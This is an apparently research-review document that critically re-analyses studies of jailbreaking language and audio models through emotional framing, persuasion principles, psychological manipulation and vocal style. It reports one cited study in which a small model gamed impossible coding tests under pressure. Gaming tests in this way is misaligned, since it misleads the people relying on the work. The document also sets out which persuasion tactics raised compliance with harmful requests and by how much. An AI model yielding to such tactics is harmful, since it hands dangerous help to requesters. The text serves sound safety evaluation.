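In the OpenAI models, compliance dropped by at least 28% with every sentence, including the advice to breathe, so any opening sentence may have had much the same effect. The drops therefore do not show that emotion makes models more careful. The grandmother sentence also made little sense in front of most of the requests. The experiment used only one sentence per framing, so it cannot separate the effect of guilt from the effect of that particular wording. The results do count against the idea that adding an emotional sentence is enough to weaken refusals in general.

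*EmoRSS* (2026) reports a similar result. In matched pairs of neutral and emotional requests, emotional wording made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B refuse harmless requests more often, but it did not consistently change how often they refused harmful ones.

*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* applies the same design more carefully to ordinary tasks. It keeps each question identical and puts before it a line expressing one of six emotions, with one version written by a person and another by GPT-4o. The emotions in the two versions differed noticeably. For fear, the person's line expressed worry about a medical case, while GPT-4o's expressed terror of making the wrong decision. A study that uses a language model to write its emotional wording, as Panda and Rai's does, may therefore be testing a more theatrical fear than most users express.

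*Sticks and Stones* tests positive, negative and neutral framings on five frontier models from 2026 in 28,000 trials, with hypotheses fixed in advance. It measures how accurately the models answer questions, not whether they refuse harmful requests. *FreakOut-LLM* (Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies harmful requests, but it puts the distressing material in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model.

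### Emotional versions of prompts from online forums

For *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) collected 198 attack prompts from Discord, Reddit, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025. They altered each prompt in 71 ways and sent the results to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The alterations included emotional manipulation, claims of expertise, translation and Base64 encoding.

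Gasmi and colleagues report that 2.0% of attempts overall produced harmful content. Emotional manipulation had the highest rate they list, 4.9%. That figure is for this one tactic, not for psychological tactics as a whole. The paper's results table gives only the most successful tactic in each of eight categories, and picking the top tactic after seeing the results tends to exaggerate its success rate.

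Gasmi and colleagues conclude that psychological manipulation dominates, contrasting a 4.9% success rate for emotional manipulation with 2.7% for Base64 encoding. But padding a prompt with harmless text, without any emotional appeal, reached 4.4%. They tested each alteration about 1,780 times (198 prompts on nine models), so emotional manipulation succeeded only about nine more times than padding, a difference chance could easily produce. Emotional manipulation usually makes a prompt longer too, so its advantage over encoding may come from the added ordinary text.

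The paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with the 2.0%. Gasmi and colleagues sort the prompts into low-risk and moderate-risk groups and report success rates of 11.3% and 16.9%, on what they describe as 22,152 tests. Both rates are well above 2.0%, so the figures can be consistent only if they came from different selections of tests.

### Persuasion with matched controls

Persuasion studies have better controls than most work on emotion, but they test less emotion than their publicity suggests. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study by a group at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, drew on seven principles of influence described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author. Across 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, persuasive wording raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%.

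The larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three reasoning models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash), which work through a problem before answering. Every request was for help making one of six regulated substances. For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive prompt and a control of similar length, tone and context. They ran each combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for 126,000 conversations in total. Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

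| Principle | What persuades | Control | Persuasive | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Having agreed to an easier request | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | Expert or official status | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | Limited time or supply | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | Praise and friendliness | 19% | 26% | 7 |
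| Reciprocity | A favour already done | 24% | 31% | 7 |

None of these principles depends on fear, grief, anger or pleading. Liking is the closest to emotion because its prompt expresses warm appreciation, but it tied for the smallest increase. The models sometimes detected the tactic, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to "butter me up". Unity can involve a family relationship, which people associate with affection, but the prompt states the relationship without expressing feeling. Scarcity might frighten a person, but the example from Meincke and colleagues presents it as a countdown in a block of computer data. Commitment alone accounts for about a third of the average increase.

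There is fairly convincing evidence that something in the persuasive prompts raised compliance, because the controls were matched, no condition had extra attempts, and the increase appeared in all 21 combinations of model and principle. But each principle has only one pair of prompts, so the 18,000 conversations per principle compare one persuasive wording with one control. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles.

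The control column is a reason to take that warning seriously. The control prompts contained no persuasion and were tested with the same models and substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%. Differences in neutral background wording therefore shifted compliance by up to 38 points, slightly more than the most effective principle did.

The starting rates also reflect how the researchers chose the substances. After a pilot, they picked ones that the models helped with only some of the time. Such borderline requests are the easiest to shift, so the same wording might have much less effect on a request that models firmly refuse.

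Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, highlights a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance for one steroid rose from 6% to 66% when the prompt presented the requester as a sister instead of a stranger. This was one of 126 combinations of model, substance and persuasion principle. The average increase for unity, the principle used here, was smaller, at 22 percentage points.

The same article describes newer models as harder to sway because the increase fell from 39 points in the preliminary study to 16 in the follow-up. But the preliminary study included an easier request, asking the model to insult the user, and used a smaller model that did not reason before answering. The difference in requests may explain the smaller increase as much as the difference in models does.

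### Persuasion on more recent models

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the result depended on the kind of request. In the door-in-the-face technique, a person makes a large request that they expect to be refused, then makes a smaller one. With Opus 5, this raised compliance by 36.5 points when the smaller request was for a bare verdict. On requests that models had refused in standard benchmarks, it lowered compliance by 13.3 points. Where Gemini 3 Flash had refused the large request, compliance fell by 28 points. Most of the benchmark requests were for material someone could use, while the verdicts were harmless by design. A persuasion technique that works on mild requests may therefore reduce compliance with dangerous ones.

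Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three of Anthropic's recent models on 7,826 harmful requests. One attack reworded each request persuasively and made no second attempt after a refusal. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, found the answer harmful. The rewordings succeeded on 3.0% of requests with Opus 4.8, 0.4% with Fable 5 and 7.6% with Fable 5.1.

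Fable 5.1's rate was higher than Fable 5's, but the two are not directly comparable because Franco used a newer model to write the rewordings for Fable 5.1. Franco also did not test the plain requests for comparison, so we cannot tell how much persuasion added. The strategies Franco lists are authority, role-play and hypothetical scenarios, none of which is emotional in itself. The results show that one-shot persuasion still occasionally works on frontier models, but they do not show that emotional appeals do.

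### Longer conversations and combined attacks

The highest success rates come from attacks that combine emotional pressure with several other techniques. Liu and Lin (2025) describe one such attack, Human-like Psychological Manipulation, in *Breaking Minds, Breaking Systems*. An attacking model estimates the target's apparent personality from its answers to harmless questions, then chooses a matching form of pressure, such as intimidation or gaslighting, and applies it over several turns. They report a mean attack success rate of 88.1% on 100 harmful requests across five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.

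The attack's reported average success rate of 88.1% is close to the 87.4% for Zeng and colleagues' persuasive prompts, which were tested on the same models but do not adapt to the target's personality. The five individual results printed for each attack actually average 89.9% and 85.7%, respectively, so the gap is either about one point or about four. Either way, psychological profiling adds little to the success rate of general persuasion. The profiling attack also checks each reply and stops at the first success, so a longer conversation gives it more chances.

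Xun, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly*, studied reasoning models that process images as well as text. Their system, EmoAgent, rewrites requests with exaggerated emotion. They report that strong emotional cues could override safety checks even when the model had identified the danger in an image. In some cases, the model's written reasoning was harmful although its final answer looked safe. A judge that checks only the final answer would miss these cases.

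However, EmoAgent changes more than the emotion in a request. According to the 2025 version of *The Emotional Baby Is Truly Deadly*, it adds emotion to requests that an earlier step has already altered. The emotion also varies, with personas that range from cloying sweetness to open aggression.

Neither attack's success rate isolates the effect of emotion, because each attack combines emotional language with other devices. If an attack succeeded 88% of the time, the same conversation with its emotional language replaced by neutral text of equal length might succeed 85% of the time, or 20%. The devices may also interact. A sad story, for example, might have no effect alone but make a role-play more believable. Testing for this requires at least four versions of each request: plain, with emotion only, with the other devices only, and with both. All four need the same number of turns and attempts,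 which is hard to arrange when an attacking model adapts to each reply, because changing its first message changes everything that follows.

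## Does a distressing context weaken refusals of plainly worded requests?

A distressing text placed before a harmful request seems to make some language models slightly more likely to answer it. The evidence comes mainly from one experiment, FreakOut-LLM, in which the attack success rate was 1.58% after neutral texts and 2.61% after stressful ones, a relative rise of 65% but an absolute rise of about one percentage point. The rise is probably not due to chance. But the stressful texts all describe danger as well as fear, so the experiment cannot show that emotion was the cause.

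### The FreakOut-LLM experiment

Kuznetsov and colleagues took most of their texts from *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, 2025), a study of how GPT-4 answers anxiety questionnaires. Five stress texts are first-person accounts of a car crash, an ambush, a natural disaster, an attack by a stranger and military service. Six relaxation texts are calming exercises, such as picturing a sunset. The two neutral texts are a passage about two-chamber legislatures and an extract from a vacuum cleaner manual.

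Each text went into the system prompt, and one of AdvBench's 520 instructions followed, unchanged, as the user's message. Most texts have a short and a long version, but the neutral ones are all short, so the main comparison uses short versions only. The HarmBench classifier judged the answers without the emotional text in its input. The table gives totals for all ten models.

| Text before the request | Queries | Harmful answers | Attack success rate |
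|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 94 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 164 | 1.58% |
| Relaxation | 31,200 | 501 | 1.61% |
| Stress | 26,000 | 679 | 2.61% |

The 65% figure compares stress text with neutral text. Compared with no text, stress text raised the rate by 0.80 points, or 44%. Neutral and relaxation texts did not raise it, which counts against the idea that any unrelated preamble of this length (about 200 tokens) weakens refusals.

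Five of the ten models changed significantly: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Medium 3.1, Command R7B and Gemini 3 Flash. Qwen3's rate tripled from 1.25% to 3.77%, and Llama's rose from 6.44% to 8.69%. These two small models account for nearly half of the average rise. Judging by the published confidence intervals, only Qwen3's change would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for ten models.

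GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 showed no significant change, but this is weak evidence that they resist emotional context. The published figures imply that each gave only two harmful answers to 1,040 requests after neutral text. With so few, even a doubling could fail to reach statistical significance. Claude Haiku 4.5's odds ratio, for example, was 2.21, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49 to 9.96.

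Most models nearly always refuse AdvBench's blunt requests. The persuasion studies found much larger shifts on requests that models already answered some of the time, and nobody has tried the stress texts on requests like those.

### Counting texts instead of queries

Kuznetsov and colleagues report p < 0.001 for stress against neutral text, treating all 36,400 queries as independent. But the queries use only seven short texts, and answers that follow the same text form a cluster. A more cautious analysis gives each text one score. Kuznetsov and colleagues publish scores by text for the five open-weight models, each based on 2,600 queries.

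| Type | Attack success rate for each short text | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | Ambush 4.19%, attack by a stranger 4.12%, disaster 3.77%, car crash 3.69%, military 3.23% | 3.80% |
| Neutral | Vacuum cleaner 2.54%, legislature 2.35% | 2.44% |
| Relaxation | Sunset 2.73%, Indian summer 2.62%, exercise written by ChatGPT 2.62%, winter 2.35%, generic 2.19%, body 1.96% | 2.41% |

All five stress texts score higher than both neutral texts. If the type of text made no difference, each of the 21 possible pairs of texts would be equally likely to score lowest, so the two neutral texts would do so one time in 21 (one-sided p = 0.048). With five stress texts and two neutral ones, this test can't give a smaller p-value, however many requests follow each text.

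Adding the six relaxation texts makes the result much stronger. All five stress texts also score above all of these, and there are 1,287 ways to choose five texts out of 13, so the one-sided p-value falls to 1/1,287, or about 0.0008. This compares stress texts with calm texts in general rather than with neutral texts alone, but the neutral and relaxation texts have almost the same mean. The stress texts average 1.4 points higher than the other eight, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.9 if the texts are independent.

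The long versions separate stress texts from relaxation texts less cleanly. The long Indian summer text, meant to relax, scored 3.04%, higher than the long military text, meant to cause stress, at 2.85%. This is the only pair in the wrong order among five stress and four relaxation texts, which gives a one-sided p-value of 2/126, or 0.016. The long military text also barely exceeded the 2.73% that the same five models scored with no text.

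The five stress texts are not fully independent. Ben-Zion and colleagues started from one military account used in training psychologists and psychiatrists, had GPT-4 draft variations, and edited them to match in style and length. The texts may therefore share features unrelated to stress. A p-value of 1/1,287 is good evidence that something they have in common raises the rate of harmful answers, but we cannot tell from the test what it is.

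### What differs besides emotion

The stress texts combine strong feeling with dangerous events, and the neutral texts have neither. Two kinds of text are missing from the experiment.

| | Calm account | Emotional account |
|---|---|---|
| Danger or violence | Missing | The five stress texts |
| No danger or violence | Legislature, vacuum cleaner | Missing |

The missing comparisons are a calm account of danger, such as an insurer's report on a car crash or an encyclopedia entry about an ambush, and an emotional account without danger, such as a widow's description of her grief after a peaceful death. If distress weakens refusals, the emotional account should raise the rate of harmful answers and the calm one should not. If dangerous subject matter is responsible, the reverse should happen.

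Three of the five existing texts involve armed conflict or an attack, and their short versions average 3.85%. The short versions of the other two, about a car crash and a natural disaster, average 3.73%, so violence between people does not seem to be necessary for the effect. Danger remains a possible cause, since all five texts contain it.

Subject matter does affect other judgements. *Bad company corrupts good morals* (2026) reports that placing violent stories before moral questions made models answer less well. For several models, when the questions concerned vulnerable groups, stories about the neglect or mistreatment of those groups worsened answers more than general homicide stories did. Some other models became overcautious and rejected harmless everyday behaviour. A similar check on FreakOut-LLM would compare violent requests with requests about fraud or hacking. If the stress texts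 increased harmful answers only for violent requests, their subject matter would be the more likely cause.

Even if emotion causes the effect, the emotion may not have to be distress. The stress texts are unpleasant and exciting, while the relaxation texts are pleasant and calm. The experiment has no text that is both pleasant and exciting, such as an account of winning a race. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), models steered to behave joyfully were much easier to jailbreak than angry or neutral ones. Making a model act joyful is different from showing it a joyful story, but the result is a reason to test positive emotions too.

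The position of the text may also matter, because a model may treat a first-person account in the system prompt as a character to play. Users cannot normally edit the system prompt, and Kuznetsov and colleagues did not test the same texts in the user's message. *Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety*, the informal SORRY-Bench test described earlier, put its sentences in the user's message. A one-sentence threat lowered median compliance by 13% to 36%, depending on the model family. That threat was aimed at the model and was much shorter than a FreakOut-LLM text, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they suggest that negative emotion has no single effect on refusals.

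Two other studies show ways to test whether wording matters. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tests opening sentences that mention a lawyer or a supreme court, along with paraphrases of similar length and style. Both versions increased refusals, but by different amounts. For the model Apertus, the original lawyer sentence led to 34 refusals out of 200 and its paraphrase to 57. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models stuck on a broken tool, includes a scrambled version of its supportive message. Scrambling a stress text in the same way would keep most of its vocabulary but remove the story. If the scrambled text increased harmful answers as much as the original, words such as "blood" or "gunfire" would explain the increase better than distress.

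Classifier errors could also create a gap this small. One extra false alarm per hundred answers, perhaps where a refusal repeats violent imagery from a stress text, would account for the whole difference. Kuznetsov and colleagues do not report checking the classifier against human labels on these answers. The classifier flagged 843 answers across the stress and neutral conditions, few enough for people to read them all.

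### Questionnaire scores

Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that the stress texts work by inducing a psychological state in the model. Their evidence is that models' scores on psychological questionnaires correlate with the attack success rate. They use terms such as "anxiety" but don't claim that models feel anything.

Ben-Zion and colleagues had already shown that the texts change such scores. They gave GPT-4 the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory's 20 statements about current feelings, such as "I am tense", and had it rate each from 1 to 4, for a total between 20 and 80. The average total was 30.8 with no text and 67.8 after a traumatic account, a level that would count as high anxiety in a person. They use the word "anxiety" only metaphorically. Each statement came straight after the account, so GPT-4 may have answered as the narrator would.

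Kuznetsov and colleagues calculated the probability a model assigned to each possible answer to a questionnaire item and combined these probabilities into a score, rather than asking the model for ratings. This requires access to token probabilities, so they did it only for the five open-weight models. Four questionnaires measured distress (worry, depression, stress overload and momentary anxiety), and a fifth measured resilience. Across 22 text versions, scores on every questionnaire correlated with the attack success rate, with an absolute value of at least 0.70. The correlation was negative for resilience and positive for the others.

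That correlation arises because stress texts have high distress scores and high success rates, while calm texts have low values for both. Within each group, all four distress scores correlate negatively with the success rate. For momentary anxiety, the correlation is −0.78 among the ten stress versions and −0.73 among the 12 others, but some of the correlations for the other three scores are close to zero. The long military text has the highest score on three of the four distress questionnaires and the lowest success rate of any stress text.

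Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that the mix of emotions matters more than their intensity. That is possible, but five stories are too few to rule out many other explanations. They also report that the scores predict success across 59,800 queries. However, each combination of text and model has one score, whatever the request, so those queries contain at most 115 different scores.

A story about an ambush can raise the probability of anxious answers and, separately, of harmful ones. Anxiety scores would then predict harmful answers without any internal state linking the two. Ben-Zion and colleagues' relaxation exercises suggest a better test. After a traumatic account, an exercise lowered GPT-4's anxiety score from 67.8 to 44.4 on average, while neutral text had little effect. If the measured state weakens refusals, adding an exercise after a stressful text should reduce harmful answers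 more than adding neutral text, such as the vacuum cleaner manual, does.

Other research suggests caution about using questionnaires to explain behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 questions about their own habits and compared their answers with human ratings of their responses to ordinary prompts. The average correlation was only 0.09, and for guardedness, which includes refusing ambiguous requests, it was −0.14. These correlations reflect differences between models, whereas FreakOut-LLM compares the same models after different texts, but they show that a reliable questionnaire can still fail to predict behaviour.

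Asking a model about its internal state can also change the activations used to measure that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tracked four states, including wellbeing, through the activations of eight models. Where a model's rating was significantly and positively linked to the matching state, that state explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when measured before the question and 13.6% when measured after it. An unrelated question about the length of the last reply shifted the activations by about as much as a question about feelings. Kuznetsov and colleagues' method doesn't ask for a rating but still puts a questionnaire item after the text, so it may have a similar problem. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), adding a pain-related pattern to a model's activations made it name pain less often in its reports, 2.0% of the time compared with 4.6% when it read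 the same transcript without the pattern.

### Emotional framing on ordinary tasks

In tests on ordinary tasks, emotional framing has usually changed scores by no more than one or two percentage points. In *Sticks and Stones*, the largest of the recent comparisons, models answered 88.9% of the neutral questions correctly. Their accuracy differed by only 0.04 percentage points between positive framings, such as praise, and negative framings, such as threats (95% confidence interval −0.34 to 0.42).

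Both kinds of framing scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below neutral, a difference that narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p ≈ 0.06). A non-emotional distraction, added after the main results were known, supported the idea that irrelevant text lowered the scores. Distraction explains the FreakOut-LLM results less easily, because a vacuum cleaner manual did not increase harmful answers in that study.

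*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found similarly small changes on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding an emotional sentence before the question changed accuracy by at most 1.8 points in any of four models. Accuracy fell by up to 7.8 points in versions that paraphrased the question. On medical questions, strengthening the emotion from "I am afraid" to "I am extremely afraid" had little further effect. Results varied more on questions about social situations.

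Smaller studies are harder to interpret. In *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that encouragement raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by up to two points and anger lowered it by about 0.1 points. But they ran no significance tests, and accuracy without emotional text ranged from 89% to 93% across their comparisons, a wider spread than any effect of emotion. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel* found that neutral prompts were generally more reliable than supportive or threatening ones.

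*Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) appears to show a much larger effect, but the "pressure" message that produced it explicitly said that a shortcut was acceptable. Usman gave a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, four programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, then replied to its first attempt in one of eight tones. The model's final answer contained signs of cheating in 11 of 20 conversations after the pressure message, in two of 20 after a threat to cancel the project, and in none after a calm message or one that shamed the model.

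Usman detected cheating by searching for phrases such as "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests". The pressure message contained both, so a model that merely repeated the message would count as cheating. A stricter measure counted code that passed all the visible tests but failed hidden ones. By that measure, the pressure message led to cheating in three of 20 conversations. Usman concludes that explicit permission was a stronger trigger than stress.

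FreakOut-LLM's one-point rise is about as large in absolute terms as the accuracy changes in the better-controlled studies, but it starts from a much lower rate. Stress multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 1.67, while emotional framing in *Sticks and Stones* multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.14. Measured by odds, the stress texts had a larger effect than we would expect from research on ordinary tasks, so the lack of controls for danger and wording matters more.

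## Does a speaker's emotion change what audio models refuse?

A speaker's emotion can change how often an audio model gives harmful answers, but whether it raises or lowers that rate depends on the model. In the main experiment, intense anger raised MiniCPM-o's rate from 3.3% to 16.9%, while fear lowered SALMONN 7B's from 34.2% to 21.7%. Averaged over all ten models, emotional and neutral speech drew harmful answers equally often, about 20% of the time.

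### Ten models and six emotions

*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this using the same wording in every voice, so the wording could not cause the differences, as it could in the text studies. A speech synthesiser, CosyVoice 2, read all 520 AdvBench instructions in a neutral voice and in angry, disgusted, fearful, happy and sad voices. Each emotional voice came in low, medium and high intensity, making 16 recordings per instruction and 8,320 in total. The synthesiser imitated clips from CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech, and Feng and colleagues kept the speaker's characteristics fixed.

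At least three annotators checked that each recording sounded natural and matched the text, then labelled its emotion and intensity. To qualify, an annotator had to match the existing labels on at least 95% of a trial set of CREMA-D clips. If the annotators did not all agree on both labels for an emotional recording, the researchers synthesised it again.

These checks show that people could recognise the emotions, but they don't rule out other differences between the recordings, such as length. Disgusted recordings lasted 8.35 seconds on average, compared with 7.41 for neutral ones and about 7 for fearful and sad ones. The listed mean for angry recordings is also 7.41, but the overall mean of 7.34 seconds implies about 7.2, so the listed figure may be an error.

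Feng and colleagues tested eight open models and two of Google's Gemini models. They measured the non-refusal rate by phrase matching and the unsafe rate with GPT-4o as the judge. They do not report checking the judge against human labels. The table shows unsafe rates, with each model's highest rate in bold. The bottom row is a simple average of the ten models.

| Model | Neutral | Angry | Disgusted | Fearful | Happy | Sad |
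|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 2.0% | **2.8%** |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | **0.4%** |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.6% | **1.0%** | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| SALMONN 7B | **34.2%** | 22.3% | 28.1% | 21.7% | 32.2% | 30.2% |
| SALMONN 13B | 72.9% | 70.8% | **81.0%** | 72.9% | 71.2% | 72.6% |
| Typhoon-audio | 64.0% | **71.8%** | 67.8% | 67.5% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
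| SpeechGPT | **17.5%** | 12.8% | 14.9% | 14.4% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 3.3% | **8.0%** | 5.6% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.7% | 3.0% | **3.1%** | 2.6% | **3.1%** | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1% | 2.8% | **4.8%** | 2.9% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Average | 19.9% | 19.3% | 20.8% | 18.9% | 20.1% | 20.0% |

No single emotion produced the highest unsafe rate in every model. SALMONN 7B and SpeechGPT gave more harmful answers to the neutral voice than to any emotional one. Across 50 comparisons with the neutral voice, emotional voices had a higher unsafe rate in 28, a lower rate in 20 and the same rate in two.

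Four models with high unsafe rates (both SALMONN models, Typhoon-audio and SpeechGPT) dominate the average. Among the other six, the mean unsafe rate rose from 1.7% for neutral speech to 2.4% for emotional speech, and MiniCPM-o accounts for nearly half of that increase.

Disgust had the highest average unsafe rate of the six voices, and fear had the lowest. This ranking does not fit the competing-objectives explanation, under which fear and sadness should weaken refusals more than disgust does.

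Feng and colleagues treat a wide gap between a model's highest and lowest rates as a sign of unstable safety, but some gap would appear by chance even if emotion had no effect. For Qwen2-Audio's unsafe rate, chance alone would produce a gap of roughly one percentage point if the answers were independent, and the observed gap was 1.6 points. The paper reports no significance tests.

### Fewer refusals without more harm

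The non-refusal rate and the unsafe rate can move in opposite directions. With SALMONN 7B, angry speech raised the non-refusal rate from 82.7% to 91.3% but lowered the unsafe rate from 34.2% to 22.3%. Perhaps the model understood angry speech less well and gave more irrelevant answers, which contain neither a refusal nor anything harmful. There were also few refusals for emotion to reduce, since more than 80% of the model's answers to speech contained no refusal phrase, whatever the emotion.

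Typhoon-audio had its highest non-refusal rate and its lowest unsafe rate with the neutral voice. SALMONN 13B had an unsafe rate of 81.0% and a non-refusal rate of 75.8% with disgusted speech, so at least 5% of those answers must have been harmful despite containing a refusal phrase.

Emotion also made some models refuse more. Qwen2-Audio's non-refusal rate was 6.92% for neutral speech (36 of 520 answers) and 2.95% for angry speech (46 of 1,560). This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The unsafe rates were 1.5% and 1.2%, which are too close to show whether anger also made the model less harmful.

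*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) describes checking that a model has understood a request before scoring its answer for safety. The study used a single neutral voice, so it provides no evidence about emotion, but the same check would show whether SALMONN 7B simply misunderstood angry speakers.

### Is medium intensity the most dangerous?

In their emotion study, Feng and colleagues conclude that medium-intensity emotion often poses the greatest risk, and suggest that models may be more vulnerable to subtle, natural expression than to exaggerated emotion. The 2026 survey of audio jailbreaks by Feng and colleagues, which shares four authors with the emotion study, repeats the claim as a finding.

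For each model, the evidence covers only the non-neutral emotion with the highest unsafe rate. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of harmful answers out of 520.

| Model and emotion | Neutral | Low | Medium | High | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, sad | 8 | 12 | 18 | 13 | Medium |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, fearful | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | Medium |
| Typhoon-audio, angry | 333 | 369 | 386 | 365 | Medium |
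| SpeechGPT, sad | 91 | 81 | 92 | 82 | Medium |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgusted | 16 | 17 | 32 | 26 | Medium |
| SALMONN 7B, happy | 178 | 180 | 151 | 171 | Low |
| SALMONN 13B, disgusted | 379 | 458 | 376 | 430 | Low |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, angry | 17 | 18 | 19 | 88 | High |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, disgusted | 9 | 14 | 17 | 18 | High |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, sad | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tied |

Medium intensity came first in five of the ten models, which is weak evidence that intensity matters. If intensity made no difference, each of the three levels would be equally likely to come first in the nine models without a tie, and medium would come first in at least five of them about 14% of the time.

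The margins are also small. In the five models where medium intensity had the most harmful answers, it led the next level by at most 17, with a lead of one in DeSTA2.5-Audio and five in Qwen2-Audio. The gaps in the other direction were much larger. Compared with medium intensity, SALMONN 13B gave 82 more harmful answers at low and MiniCPM-o gave 69 more at high. Across all ten models, medium intensity had the fewest harmful answers, with 1,100 against 1,157 for low and 1,198 for high.

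MiniCPM-o's response to anger is the clearest sign that an emotional voice can make a model less safe. The model gave 88 harmful answers when the speaker's anger was high-intensity, compared with 17 for neutral speech, while low and medium anger had almost no effect. Even if none of the 17 requests answered in the neutral voice were among the 88, which is the least favourable case for McNemar's test, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a billion times if high-intensity anger made no difference.

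That calculation rules out luck across requests, but the effect could still come from a peculiarity of the recordings. Feng and colleagues do not report how many CREMA-D clips the synthesiser imitated for each emotion and intensity. If all 520 high-intensity angry recordings imitate one actor's clip, they form a single cluster. Repeating the test with angry clips from 20 actors would show whether the effect comes from anger or from one clip.

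### Emotion mixed with age, gender and wording

*StyleBreak* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects, but its attack changes several things at once. GPT-4 first rewrites a harmful request in emotional language. CosyVoice 2 then reads it aloud in one of 70 voice styles, which combine seven emotions, five age groups and two genders. A small neural network, trained on 200 AdvBench requests, chooses which style to try for each new request.

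Li and colleagues tested the attack on 50 other requests and four open models: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, MERaLiON and Ultravox. They allowed three attempts per request and added the parts of the attack one at a time. The averages below cover the four models.

| Version of the attack | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original wording in a plain synthetic voice | 4.5% |
| With emotional rewriting | 12.1% |
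| With varied emotion, age and gender in the voice | 19.2% |
| With the trained network choosing the style | 26.9% |

Each addition raised the rate by seven or eight points. We can't tell from these steps how much of the increase is due to vocal emotion, because emotion, age and gender were added at the same time. The rewriting step also changes more than feeling. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, it turns a blunt question into a hesitant, polite one.

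In a separate test that comes closer to isolating the effect of the voice, Li and colleagues kept the original wording and varied only the vocal emotion. The attack success rate rose by an average of 9.1 points. Ultravox was by far the most sensitive model, with success rates 4.6 to 6.8 times as high as for plain speech, depending on the emotion.

Even here, the speaker may have changed along with the emotion. For each of the 70 styles, the researchers sampled five reference clips from GigaSpeech, a large collection of transcribed speech, so an angry clip and a happy clip could come from different people. The speaker's identity seems to matter a lot. Attacks succeeded 13.3 points more often with elderly voices than with children's, and 8.3 points more often with male voices than with female ones. Those gaps are about as large as the average effect of emotion. Feng and colleagues used the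 same synthesiser but kept the speaker fixed, and found almost no average effect, so differences between speakers may explain some of the 9.1 points.

The two studies also score answers differently. *StyleBreak* calculates its attack success rate with an automatic classifier that checks whether a model directly answered a harmful request. Under the full attack, Ultravox often said it would help but gave no explicitly harmful content.

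Li and colleagues also applied the full attack to two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o, using the network they had trained on Qwen2-Audio to select styles. The attack success rate on GPT-4o rose by 2.1 to 9.5 points, depending on which existing jailbreak they combined with the styles. The wording and the speaker changed along with the emotion here too, so these results don't isolate the effect of emotion.

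### Laughs, screams and background noise

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested emotion alongside edits without emotional content. They converted thousands of harmful questions to speech and made 20 altered versions of each. Two versions added laughter or screaming, which the researchers class as emotion, and the rest changed the loudness, speed, pitch, intonation, background noise or speaker's voice. They tested each recording once on each of nine models, and counted an answer as a success if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged it harmful and it was longer than 50 words.

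The table shows changes in percentage points for five of the models, on the more explicit questions.

| Change to the recording | SALMONN 7B | SALMONN 13B | Qwen2-Audio | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | GPT-4o Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with original speech | 31.4% | 31.3% | 16.8% | 18.2% | 0.7% |
| Laughter | +2.8 | +23.2 | −4.4 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Screaming | +18.0 | +20.7 | −3.7 | −8.1 | −0.4 |
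| Machine noise | +20.3 | +28.6 | −6.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
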